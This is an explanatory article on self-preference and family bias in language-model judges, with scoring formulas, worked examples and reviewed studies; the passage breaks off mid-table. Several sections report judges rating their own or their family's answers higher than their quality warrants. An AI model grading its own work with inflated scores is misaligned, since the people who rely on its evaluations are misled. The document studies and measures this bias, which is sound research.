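# Do language-model judges score work from their own model family more harshly?

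## What would it mean for a model judge to be harder on its own family?

Language models are the programs that write the responses in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model judge is a language model that scores, ranks or criticises work, usually written by another language model. Developers and researchers use model judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of the work, such as an essay or a piece of advice, has no single right answer that an ordinary program could check.

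The companies that build the models being tested also build the judges, so a judge often grades work from its own model family, meaning models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the Claude or GPT models. Most research on this situation warns of favouritism. A less familiar possibility is that a judge grades its own family more harshly because training has taught it to avoid anything that looks like self-praise. Testing that idea requires careful definitions, because a judge can give its own family low scores for several different reasons.

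### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a prompt containing the original question, the answer to grade and some instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical grading prompt. It tells the judge to be impartial, lists qualities to weigh, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and asks for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can extract. Because the explanation comes first, it becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the score. Harshness could appear in the explanation, the score, or both.

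This format is called single answer grading, pointwise scoring or direct assessment. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* points out that pairwise comparison also has limited use when there is no second answer to compare. Absolute scores avoid both problems, but Zheng and colleagues warned that they are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

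A newer format breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the judge marks each one as met or not met. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied several rubric benchmarks, including HealthBench, which tests medical chat assistants on 5,000 cases with a total of 48,562 criteria. Some of these criteria are negative, so an answer loses marks by meeting them.

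The judging format affects how clearly a study can show harshness. In a pairwise comparison, a judge that picks another model's answer over one from its own family may have marked its family's answer down or the other answer up, and the verdict is the same either way. Absolute scores and met-or-not-met verdicts can show a penalty more directly, but some judges are strict with every model, so a low score alone doesn't show that a judge is harder on its own family.

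People accept model judges largely because the good ones agree with human graders. Excluding ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while two human experts matched each other 81% of the time. Model judges now rank models on public benchmarks, where a small bias in either direction can change the order. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gap of only 1.09 percentage points between adjacent models in one snapshot of the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard.

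Judges' grades are also used to train models. In one set-up from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini grades each answer on a scale, and a simple formula turns the grade into the reward that the model in training learns to increase. If the judge gave unfairly low grades to some style of answer, the model would learn to avoid that style.

A third use of model judges is grading code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual practice as running unit tests to check whether the program works and having a model judge grade the code's overall quality against a rubric. Its example is a fix for a login system that accepts empty passwords. The tests can confirm that the system now rejects them, but the judge has to assess whether the fix is clean and readable. A developer who uses one company's models both to write code and to review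 it has set up a same-family judgement, perhaps without thinking about it.

### What a judge could take to be its own

The simplest case is a judge grading text that the same model wrote. *Self-preference* means rating that text higher than its quality warrants. The main difficulty is determining what rating the quality warrants, since a strong model will often deserve the high marks it gives itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticises the common practice of subtracting the scores a judge gives to others from the scores it gives itself, because the difference mixes bias with merit.

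Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by using tasks where a program can check whether an output meets each criterion. They measure how often a judge passes its own output on criteria that the output fails, and divide that rate by how often the judge makes the same mistake for unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all models gets 1. A ratio below 1 would mean that the judge wrongly passes its own failures less often than those of unrelated models.

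A judge shows *family preference* when it favours the output of other models in its family, as it would if Google's larger Gemma 3 model graded the smaller one too generously. Pombal and colleagues measure this with a second ratio that excludes the judge's own output, so that self-preference isn't counted as family preference. The reason for family preference is less obvious than the reason for self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) suggests that models with a common architecture or common training data may share an "evaluation lens", which would make a related model's answers look good to the judge even if it had no notion that they were related.

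A model can also react to its developer's name, even when it has no work to judge. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two names beside each. The models overwhelmingly put their own names beside the pleasant words, and did the same with the names of their developers and the developers' chief executives. Such an attachment (or an aversion, if one existed) could affect the grade of any work that carries the company's name, including work that no model wrote.

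A judge can identify an author from the text itself or from being told. In *blind grading*, the prompt doesn't say who produced the work, so style and content are the only clues. Models seem to use these clues poorly. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could tell which of ten models had written a passage, and their answers were close to random guessing. For passages of 100 words, 94% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although those families made up only 40% of the real authors. The question is still open, because Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But a judge may also respond to a familiar style without identifying the author, because it scores predictable text higher. Blind results are therefore weak evidence about how a judge behaves when the prompt names the author.

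An *author label* is wording in the prompt that attributes the work to an author, truly or falsely. Labels give an experimenter much better control because the same text can go to the same judge twice with only the label changed. The difference between the two scores is the *label effect*. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed each judge its own work and others' work, each under both the label "your own selection" and the label "another language model". They also had blind scores, so they could tell whether the first label, the second, or both changed a score.

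Even with a label, a judge may not be able to tell which work is its own. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o's strong preference for its own name disappeared when they used OpenAI's programming interface, which lacks the opening line telling the model that it is ChatGPT. When they asked the model which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0. The preference returned when they added a line stating the model's true identity. A test that asks GPT-4o to judge work labelled "written by GPT-4o", without telling the model that it is GPT-4o, may therefore not measure self-judgement.

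For that reason, "the judge believes the work is its own" should be taken to mean only that the prompt, or possibly the style of the work, contains information about authorship that links the work to whatever identity the model has been given, and that this changes the model's output. The phrase does not imply that the model has an inner conviction.

### Where the expectation of favouritism comes from

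The idea that model judges favour their own answers dates from the early days of the method. Zheng and colleagues took the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and tested for the effect with MT-bench, their set of 80 two-turn questions. Six models answered the questions, and the researchers compared each model's win rate under model judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher rate. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

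The researchers were more cautious about this result than its later reputation suggests. The judges also favoured some other models, the data were limited, and the differences were small, so the researchers wrote that they could not determine whether the bias was real. They also noted that a better test would be hard because nobody can easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

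Their prompts labeled the answers only "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", so the original observation of self-preference concerns blind grading and could not show what happens when a judge is told whose work it is reading.

### Compensatory rigour and its rivals

The opposite expectation starts from how developers train chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) moves a model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers begin with a model that can already predict text and teach it the question-and-answer format by having it imitate chosen examples, a step that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as a prerequisite. People then compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number *r*. In the standard version, described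 in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the original model so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

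A model can pick up whatever manner its raters like in this way, and that may include modesty. Lehr and colleagues noted that a model trained to be polite might credit its rival with more good qualities than itself, but their experiments found a strong effect in the opposite direction.

*Compensatory rigour* is the unproven hypothesis that a model judge gives the same work a lower score or a sharper critique when it attributes the work to its own family than when it attributes it to another source. Under this hypothesis, uninvolved judges who see the same work with the same labels do not show this difference.

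In symbols, let *S*(*j*, *w*, *A*) be the score that judge *j* gives to work *w* under a label naming developer A, and let D be some other developer. The label effect for that judge is

*E*(*j*) = *S*(*j*, *w*, *A*) − *S*(*j*, *w*, *D*).

Compensatory rigour predicts that *E* is negative for A's own judge and about zero for judges from companies other than A and D. For critiques, the number or severity of the faults replaces the score, and the sign should flip.

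Four other patterns could be mistaken for a judge being harder on its own family. Suppose three judges, one each from developers A, B and C, score the same short program out of 10 three times: with no label, with the label "written by A's model", and with the label "written by D's model". The scores below are invented, and each row shows one pattern on its own.

| Pattern | A's judge: no label | A's judge: label A | A's judge: label D | B and C, average: no label | B and C, average: label A | B and C, average: label D |
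|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory rigour | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Favouritism | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| General strictness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reputation effect | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| No effect | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Favouritism is easy to tell from compensatory rigour because it raises a judge's scores for its own family instead of lowering them. General strictness is easier to mistake for compensatory rigour. If A's judge is equally strict whatever the label, someone who looked only at the scores under label A would find it giving 5 where its peers give 7, and might wrongly report that it is tougher on its own family.

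A reputation effect is harder to rule out. If A's models have a reputation for writing poor code, every judge, including A's, may mark the program down on seeing the label. A's judge would then give the same three scores as under compensatory rigour, so testing it further could not distinguish the two explanations without scores from B's and C's judges.

Chae and colleagues dealt with reputation differently, by using labels that name no company, such as "another language model", which carries no particular reputation. However, the second half of the definition then no longer applies, because every judge that reads "your own selection" is involved and there are no uninvolved judges to compare it with. Named and anonymous labels test somewhat different questions, and a convincing case for compensatory rigour would probably need both.

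The last row matters because noise can look like bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than a competitor's. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for that answer anyway, then swapped in a similarly poor answer from another model and measured again. The substitute received much of the same undeserved support. On their estimate, a judge's uncertainty about hard questions accounts for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they found when reproducing four earlier studies. Their work concerns apparent favouritism, but unreliable judging could produce apparent harshness in the same way.

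Real judges may also mix these patterns. Suppose A's excellent reputation adds one point to every judge's score for work labeled A, but A's judge also takes one point off for its own family. B and C then go from 7 to 8 under label A, while A's judge stays at 7. This case doesn't meet the literal definition because the score from A's judge never fell. But A's judge didn't add the point that the other judges added, so calling it neutral seems wrong. The sensible measure is the label effect for A's judge minus the average label effect for the bystanders, which is −1 both here and in the first row of the table.

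None of these numbers can establish the motive that the name suggests. A judge might mark down its own family's work because training rewarded the appearance of impartiality, or for some unrelated reason, and the scores would be the same. The lower score may also be more accurate. The judge that dropped its score from 7 to 6 on seeing its own developer's name may have been looking at a program that deserved a 6, and checking that requires a standard of quality from outside the panel of judges.

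## How can harshness towards one's own family be told apart from general strictness?

A judge may give a low score because the work is poor, because it is strict with everyone, because of who wrote the work, because of a label in the prompt, or by chance. Writing the score as a sum of these parts shows what a given study can measure:

*S*(*j*, *w*, *L*) = *Q*(*w*) + *V*(*j*) + *F*(*j*, *w*) + *T*(*j*, *L*) + ε

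*Q*(*w*) is the quality of the work, on the same scale as the scores. *V*(*j*) is judge severity, a constant added to every score judge *j* gives. It is negative for a strict judge and positive for a lenient one. *F*(*j*, *w*) is the own-family effect, which is zero unless the work actually comes from the judge's family. *T*(*j*, *L*) is the shift that label *L* produces, which is zero in blind grading. The label effect defined earlier is therefore *T*(*j*, A) − *T*(*j*, D). ε is noise that varies between runs.

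Compensatory rigour should appear mainly in *T*, as a negative shift when the label names the judge's own model family. It could also make *F* negative if the judge recognises the author from the style, but *F* would also be negative if the judge gave low scores for a habit common in its family's prose, whoever it thought the author was.

Researchers observe only *S*, so they estimate the other terms by subtracting one score from another. Which terms cancel depends on which scores they subtract. The first three comparisons below assume blind grading, and all but the last assume enough runs to average out the noise.

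| Comparison | What drops out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One judge: its own family's work against other work | Severity | Own-family effect, mixed with differences in quality |
| One work: the author's own judge against other judges | Quality | Own-family effect, mixed with differences in severity |
| The gap between judges on the family's work, minus their gap on other work | Quality and severity | Own-family effect |
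| Same judge and work, two labels | Quality, severity and own-family effect | Label effect, including reputation |
| That label effect, minus the average for uninvolved judges | Reputation as well | The part of the label effect peculiar to the judge |
| Same judge, work and label, run again | Everything except noise | Noise |

### A panel in which nobody is biased

Suppose developers A, B and C each have one model, which writes one piece of work and judges all three. Works a, b and c have quality 9, 8 and 7. The judges' severities are −0.6 for A, 0 for B and +0.3 for C. Grading is blind, there is no noise, and no judge treats its own work differently from the other two.

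| | Work a (by A) | Work b (by B) | Work c (by C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Judge A's score | 8.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Judge B's score | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Judge C's score | 9.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |

In A's row, A gives its own work 8.4 and the other two works an average of 6.9. This gap of 1.5 exactly matches the difference in quality, though it looks like favouritism. In the first column, the other judges give work a an average of 9.15, which is 0.75 more than A gives it, so here A looks harsh on itself. Judge C looks harsh on itself in its row, where it gives its own work 1.5 less than the average it gives the others, but lenient in its column, where it gives its own work 0.6 more than its peers do.

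*Play Favorites* describes earlier research as split between these two approaches. In the second, the outside judge could also be a human.

A difference of differences can separate the two. It takes A's gap with its peers on its own work and subtracts its average gap on other models' work. A scores its own work 0.75 below consensus, but it is also 0.75 below on work b (7.4 against 8.15) and work c (6.4 against 7.15). The result is −0.75 − (−0.75) = 0, which correctly shows that A is no harsher on its own work than on the others'.

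If A's judge took a point off its own work, it would score that work 7.4 instead of 8.4. That is still 0.5 above the average it gives the others, so the comparison along the row would still suggest favouritism. The gap with consensus would grow to −1.75, which overstates the harshness. The difference of differences would be −1, the size of the penalty.

### Why some judge always looks strict

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, built their measure of bias on peer consensus. They work at Visa Research, and they reported that two of the five judges they studied scored their own work below what their peers gave it. Their consensus deviation for a panel of *n* judges is

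*D*(*j*, *w*) = *S*(*j*, *w*) − [the sum of the other judges' scores for *w*] / (*n* − 1).

For any one work, these deviations always add up to zero. To see why, let *M* be the average of all *n* scores for the work, including the judge's own. The scores then total *nM*, so the other judges' scores total *nM* − *S*(*j*, *w*). Substituting this gives

*D*(*j*, *w*) = *S*(*j*, *w*) − [*nM* − *S*(*j*, *w*)] / (*n* − 1) = [*n* / (*n* − 1)] × [*S*(*j*, *w*) − *M*].

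The deviations of a set of numbers from their average sum to zero, and multiplying each deviation by the same constant doesn't change that. In the example, the deviations on work a are −0.75 for A, +0.15 for B and +0.6 for C.

So unless all the judges agree, at least one of them must come out below consensus, even if they are all fair. If C became one point more lenient, the deviations of A and B would each fall by half a point, although neither had changed its scores. In a panel of five, the other judges' deviations would each fall by a quarter of a point. If a very strict judge with severity −1.5 replaced C, judge A's deviation would move from −0.75 to +0.15, and A would look slightly generous instead of harsh.

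Wang and colleagues state that their measure is relative. They also stress that leaving the judge out of its own consensus keeps its scores from shifting that consensus, and they calculate that including it would shrink every deviation by 20% in a panel of five. That is correct, but the formula above shows that the exclusion changes only the size of the deviations, not their signs or the order of the judges. It doesn't correct for a judge's general severity. Checking for that requires looking at how the judge scores other models' work, and in their data Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored GPT-5.1 about as far below consensus as it scored itself.

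The difference of differences can mislead because the other judges may be biased too. If B and C in the original example each added a point to their own work while A stayed neutral, A's deviation on work a would still be −0.75, but on b and c it would become −1.25, because the consensus on each of those works would include its author's inflated score. A would then score +0.5, as if it favoured itself. If B and C each took a point off their own work instead, A would appear half a point harsh towards its own.

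A researcher can avoid this by leaving each work's author out of the consensus for that work, or by adding judges that have no work in the competition. To measure harshness towards a family, the researcher has to exclude every judge from the author's family. Otherwise, another judge from that family with the same bias shifts the consensus towards its own score, and the measured effect is too small.

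### Fitting the whole panel at once

With ten judges and hundreds of works, it is easier to let a statistical model do the subtraction. Chae and colleagues used a mixed-effects model in their blind experiment, in which ten models each made 30 selections of story ingredients from a common pool and then scored all 300 selections:

score = β₀ + β_S × is_self + (1 | judge) + (1 | selector) + (1 | selection)

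The variable "is_self" is 1 when the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise, so β_S is the average change in score when a judge scores its own work. The terms in brackets are random intercepts. "(1 | judge)" adjusts scores up or down for each judge, which accounts for how strict that judge is. "(1 | selector)" does the same for each selector and captures how good that model's selections usually are. The last term allows selections by the same model to differ in quality and accounts for many scores being given to the same selection.

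Random intercepts treat the adjustments as a sample scattered around zero, which pulls an extreme adjustment towards zero when little data supports it. To study families, one would add a second variable for work by other models in the judge's family, so that harshness towards that work can differ in size from harshness towards the judge's own.

In their labelled experiment, the researchers used variables for the label shown, the true source and the combination of the two. This separates *T* from *F* in the notation above, and it also tests whether a label has the same effect on work the judge actually produced as on work from other sources.

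A single β_S averages the effect over judges, so it is poorly suited to testing a hypothesis about how particular companies train their models. If one judge scored its own work half a point lower and another scored its own half a point higher, β_S could be zero. Chae and colleagues therefore also fitted a version in which the effect could vary by judge, and it varied substantially.

The sum at the top of this section also assumes that a strict judge takes the same amount off every score, but some judges compress the scale instead. Suppose B and C give the three works their true quality, 9, 8 and 7, while A keeps only 80% of each work's distance from the middle score of 8 and gives 8.8, 8.0 and 7.2. A's deviations are −0.2, 0 and +0.2, and the difference of differences is −0.3. A appears harsh on itself only because it wrote the best work and underrates all good work. If A had written the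 worst work, the same compression would look like favouritism.

This may partly explain Chae and colleagues' results. Two of their ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion. Excluding these two judges reduced β_S from +0.18 on a seven-point scale to practically zero.

The regression in *Play Favorites* deals with squeezed scales by giving each judge a slope as well as a constant:

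score = α + δ_j + β_j × reference + γ_j × own + λ_F × family + η_d + error

The reference is an outside estimate of quality, here the average mark from three human raters. The slope β_j measures how closely judge *j* follows it, and δ_j is the judge's severity. The self-preference term γ_j is negative if the judge scores its own answers lower than equally good answers from others. The family term λ_F applies only to answers from other models in the judge's family. α sets the general level of scores, and η_d adjusts it for each criterion. In the paper's illustration, the slope is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so an answer that deserves 0.5 gets 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

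An outside reference also helps because, without one, a statistical model can estimate an author's quality only from the judges' scores, so any error all the judges share is counted as quality. *Beyond the Surface* uses what it calls gold judgments for a similar purpose.

But this method depends on a good reference, and human raters have their own preferences. *Play Favorites* assumes that judges and humans share any preference unrelated to authorship, such as a liking for long answers. If a judge likes length more than the humans do, and its own answers happen to be short, the regression will show the judge being harsh towards itself when it only prefers longer text.

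### When the judge can't tell good work from bad

Averaging many runs removes noise from random sampling, but it doesn't help much if the judge can't tell which answer is right. Such a judge may be wrong in the same way every time, and its mistakes are likely to involve its own answers, because the questions it can't judge are often the ones it couldn't answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges' harmful self-preference, meaning votes for their own incorrect answers, persisted particularly on tasks where the judge did poorly.

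The swap that Roytburg and colleagues used, with another model's losing answer in place of the judge's own, provides a baseline for this problem. The substitute must have lost to the same competitor on the same question, and the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. The corrected bias is

probability of a vote for the judge's own losing answer − probability of a vote for another model's losing answer.

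On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the small model Llama 3.2 3B gave its own losing answers an average probability of 30.6% and other models' losing answers about 35.7%. Its corrected bias, the difference between the two, was −5.1 points, although the 30.6% alone would usually be read as a lot of undeserved support for its own answers. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own losing answers 54.1%, and its corrected bias was 20 points, which is still large but based on only 20 questions.

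The correction also changes which judges look worst, so choosing a judge by its raw rate can be a mistake. On a set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower raw rates, at 25.8%, but after the correction it had the highest bias of the eleven judges, at 10.3 points.

The earlier estimate that uncertainty explains 89.6% of self-preference on average is based on 37,448 comparisons. The researchers report that after the correction, 44% of experiments show no bias or a negative bias, and about half are no longer statistically significant.

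The 89.6% figure needs careful interpretation because it has been described as three different quantities. Roytburg and colleagues first presented it, in January 2026, as a possible reduction in measurement error. The abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives it as the share of the total "self-preference probability mass" in results that remain significant. The plain-language summary on the same conference page gives it as the share of reported instances that lack the signature of true self-preference. The paper's conclusion that only 10.4% of the bias exceeds the baseline is consistent with an average reduction of 89.6%.

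An average reduction can also hide bias that remains in individual judges. When a judge's corrected bias is negative, its reduction exceeds 100%, which cancels some of the other judges' remaining bias in the average. The reductions for MATH500 include 63% for Qwen2.5-72B and 118% for Llama 3.3 70B, so the average of 98.8% makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is.

The largest negative values come from news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own losing summaries than for other models' losing summaries. This is only weak evidence that the judges were harsher on themselves. The substitutes for GPT-4 came from later models such as DeepSeek-V3, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, even if both lost to the same competitor. The researchers found that substitutes generally matched the judges well in overall win rates,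 but a match on average doesn't guarantee one for a particular judge and task. The significance test also appears to check only for favouritism, so even a strong result in the opposite direction counts as not significant.

The substitutes could also have hidden a family effect, since some came from the judge's own family. If a judge were equally harsh on itself and on other models in its family, comparing its scores for the two would not reveal that harshness. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis without same-family substitutes and the results barely changed, which makes this less of a concern.

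They also measured how uncertain each vote was, using binary entropy, which is 1 when the judge is split evenly and 0 when it is sure. On questions the judge had got wrong, its average uncertainty when judging its own answer correlated strongly with its average uncertainty when judging a substitute (a correlation of 0.85). This supports the idea that hard questions cause much of the trouble, but it can't rule out a bias, because entropy is the same whether the judge has a 70% or a 30% chance of voting for itself.

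A test for harshness would also need different questions, ones the judge answered correctly, where unfair severity would show up. When a judge's own answer is wrong, voting against it is correct, so extra severity makes the judge more accurate. The test would compare how often the judge rejects its own correct answer with a baseline of how often it rejects another model's correct answer, when each is paired with the same wrong answer. A judge that is merely confused should reject both about equally often.

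## Do judges mark their own family down when the author is hidden?

In blind grading, most of the judges that researchers have tested are neutral towards their own model family or slightly generous to it. A few Llama, Qwen and Claude judges have scored their own family more harshly, but none of these families has done so consistently across tasks or studies.

Blind grading only partly tests compensatory rigour, because a judge that can't tell who wrote the work has nothing to compensate for. It does provide baseline scores, before an author label can raise or lower them.

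### Own answers scored against human ratings

Researchers at Amazon Web Services applied the regression in *Play Favorites* to 5,364 answers that nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral families gave to 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and faithfulness to the source text. The same nine models then judged all the answers.

After adjusting for the human ratings, the researchers found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. The effects are small, around 0.02, but most average scores lie between 0.90 and 1.0, so a difference of that size can change a ranking.

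The exception was Llama 3 8B, which scored its own answers significantly lower than equally good answers from other models. The gap was much larger for faithfulness than for the other qualities. Human raters saw hardly any difference in faithfulness between the nine models, but the Llama judges gave lower scores, particularly to their own answers. The researchers suggest these judges may score their own answers too harshly on faithfulness.

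Errors in the human ratings could also explain why Llama 3 8B looks harsh on itself. The raters' agreement on faithfulness, corrected for chance, was only 0.15, where 1 would be perfect. If they missed real errors, the regression would treat a judge's deductions for those errors as bias. Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest models in the set, so missed errors would tend to make it look harsh on itself and make a strong model look too kind to itself. However, Llama 3 8B's result stayed negative when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from an uninvolved model family.

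Chance is harder to rule out. With 90% confidence intervals, about one of the nine judges would be expected to look biased even if none were. The negative result also covers only Llama 3 8B's own answers, not those of the larger model in its family.

Most judges favoured themselves less on summaries than on open-ended questions. The researchers suggest that training on older summarisation data may have taught models to prefer summaries by people or by a teacher model, which would counteract a natural preference for their own. This explanation resembles compensatory rigour, but the researchers couldn't test it without access to the training data.

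### How a strong family can make its judge look biased

Awuni and colleagues looked for family preference in four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each of 194 prompts, judges from each family compared every pair of the families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, each answer got half a point.

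Each comparison hands out exactly one point, so no judge can be strict with everyone. The four families' average shares always add up to 2, whoever is judging. If a judge gives its own family an average share of *P*, the other three families average (2 − *P*)/3. The obvious measure of bias subtracts one from the other:

*P* − (2 − *P*)/3 = (4/3) × (*P* − 0.5)

A family with good answers will get more than 0.5 from any fair judge, so this measure mostly reflects the quality of the answers. It correlated at 0.95 with a separate estimate of how strong each family's answers were. Subtracting the average share that the other three judges give the same family corrects for this by comparing judges while keeping the family fixed.

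| Family | Share from its own judge | Average share from other judges | Uncorrected bias | Corrected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | about +0.06 | +0.084 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | about +0.06 | +0.034 |

Before the correction, Yi's judge looks neutral and Qwen's looks strongly biased. Afterwards the two have the same bias, and all four families get significantly more support from their own judge than from the others, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Quality that people can see doesn't seem to explain this preference either. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdict to the statistical model left the family effect almost unchanged.

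The corrected figures probably overstate Llama's favouritism. Any extra support that Gemma's judge gives Gemma has to come from the other families, including Llama. If the other judges all favour their own families, they each mark Llama down a little, and a neutral Llama judge looks generous by comparison. If each judge takes its extra support equally from its three rivals, the estimated biases are about 7 points for Gemma, 6 each for Yi and Qwen, and 1.3 for Llama. The original estimate for Llama has a confidence interval from 0.7 to 6.0 points, so after this adjustment its judge could be neutral or even slightly harsh towards its own family.

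The judges were also unreliable. They changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Splitting the point in those cases removes the effect of order, but it also hides any favouritism or harshness. The average family effect was 21.1 points among the pairs with consistent verdicts, but those pairs are unrepresentative, so this isn't a better estimate.

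A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave almost the same average, 6.6 points. The effect remained clear for Gemma and Yi, but the intervals for Qwen and Llama reached zero. Both runs used the same answers. If the panel's large or small models wrote those answers, some judges in one of the runs must have graded their own work, which the design was supposed to avoid.

### Why a judge might like its family's text without recognising it

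A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to a judge. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, judges gave the tokens in their own family's answers a typical probability of about 50%, compared with about 25% for other families' answers.

Predictability accounted for much of the family effect. Judges had about 35% higher odds of supporting an answer from their own family before the researchers controlled for predictability, and about 12% higher odds afterwards, which was still significant. The researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference, because something else could make a family's text both more predictable and more appealing to its own judge. A proper test would change an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

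If familiarity matters, a judge could favour its own family's work without knowing who wrote it. Any tendency to score that work more harshly would lower the total score only if it outweighed this advantage.

Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with predictability. In their data, self-preference was more closely related to answer length and to a judge's ability to recognise its own text. Judges that were better at recognising their own work favoured it more. If compensatory rigour were at work, they would have been harder on it.

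### Answers that a program can check

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* examined this using tasks with checkable answers and found that some, but not all, of the self-preference was deserved. Similarly, a weak model that gives its own answers low marks may be scoring them accurately.

Pombal and colleagues built on that work and calculated their ratio for twelve judges. As before, a ratio above 1 means that a judge is more lenient towards its own failures. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the judges decided whether code would pass each of 5,685 tests. Eight judges were clearly more lenient with their own code, and none was clearly stricter.

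GPT-5 had by far the highest ratio on the programming tasks, at 20.15. It judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code, and dividing by that small error rate produces a large ratio. Its failures might also have been harder to spot. When the researchers grouped the problems by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

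The clearest negative results in the blind studies came from HealthBench, the medical benchmark. The ratios were 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.80 for Llama 4 Scout, 0.90 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.96 for Qwen 3 4B, all with confidence intervals entirely below 1. On the programming tasks, the same judges had ratios of 1.34, 1.17, 1.71 and 2.21, respectively.

The medical results have a weaker reference because no program can check whether advice is clear or sympathetic. The researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, which they note makes self-preference look smaller than it is. A ratio below 1 shows only that a judge is more accurate about its own failures than about other models' failures, not that it rejects its own good work.

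In total HealthBench scores, however, neither Scout nor Haiku was harsh on itself. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with the reference and subtracted the judge's average leniency. On a 100-point scale, Scout overrated itself by 2.6 points after this adjustment, and the ten judges outside the Llama family overrated it by an average of 2.5. Haiku overrated itself by 1.0 point, and judges outside the Claude family overrated it by an average of 0.8.

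Maverick judged itself more harshly than other judges did, scoring itself 0.2 points too low while the judges outside its family scored it an average of 2.7 points too high. Much of that gap comes from the small Gemma and Qwen judges, which often disagreed with the reference. Qwen 3 235B and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were the two unrelated judges that agreed with the reference most often, and Maverick scored itself only 0.9 and 1.6 points lower than they did, respectively. This may be real harshness, but the evidence comes from one benchmark, and Maverick was more lenient with itself on the programming tasks.

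### A small negative and a null result

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) had small models write comments on short stories and larger models choose the more constructive comments in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*. They compared the win rate each judge gave its own family with the win rate the other two judges gave that family. The Gemma judge's rate was 3.80 percentage points higher and the Llama judge's was 2.63 points higher, but Qwen 2.5 72B's was 2.78 points lower. The researchers describe Qwen as seemingly more critical of its own family.

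The full results suggest another explanation. Each figure below is the win rate a judge gave a family minus the average win rate the other two judges gave it, in percentage points.

| Judge | Gemma's comments | Llama's comments | Qwen's comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +3.80 | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
| Qwen | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

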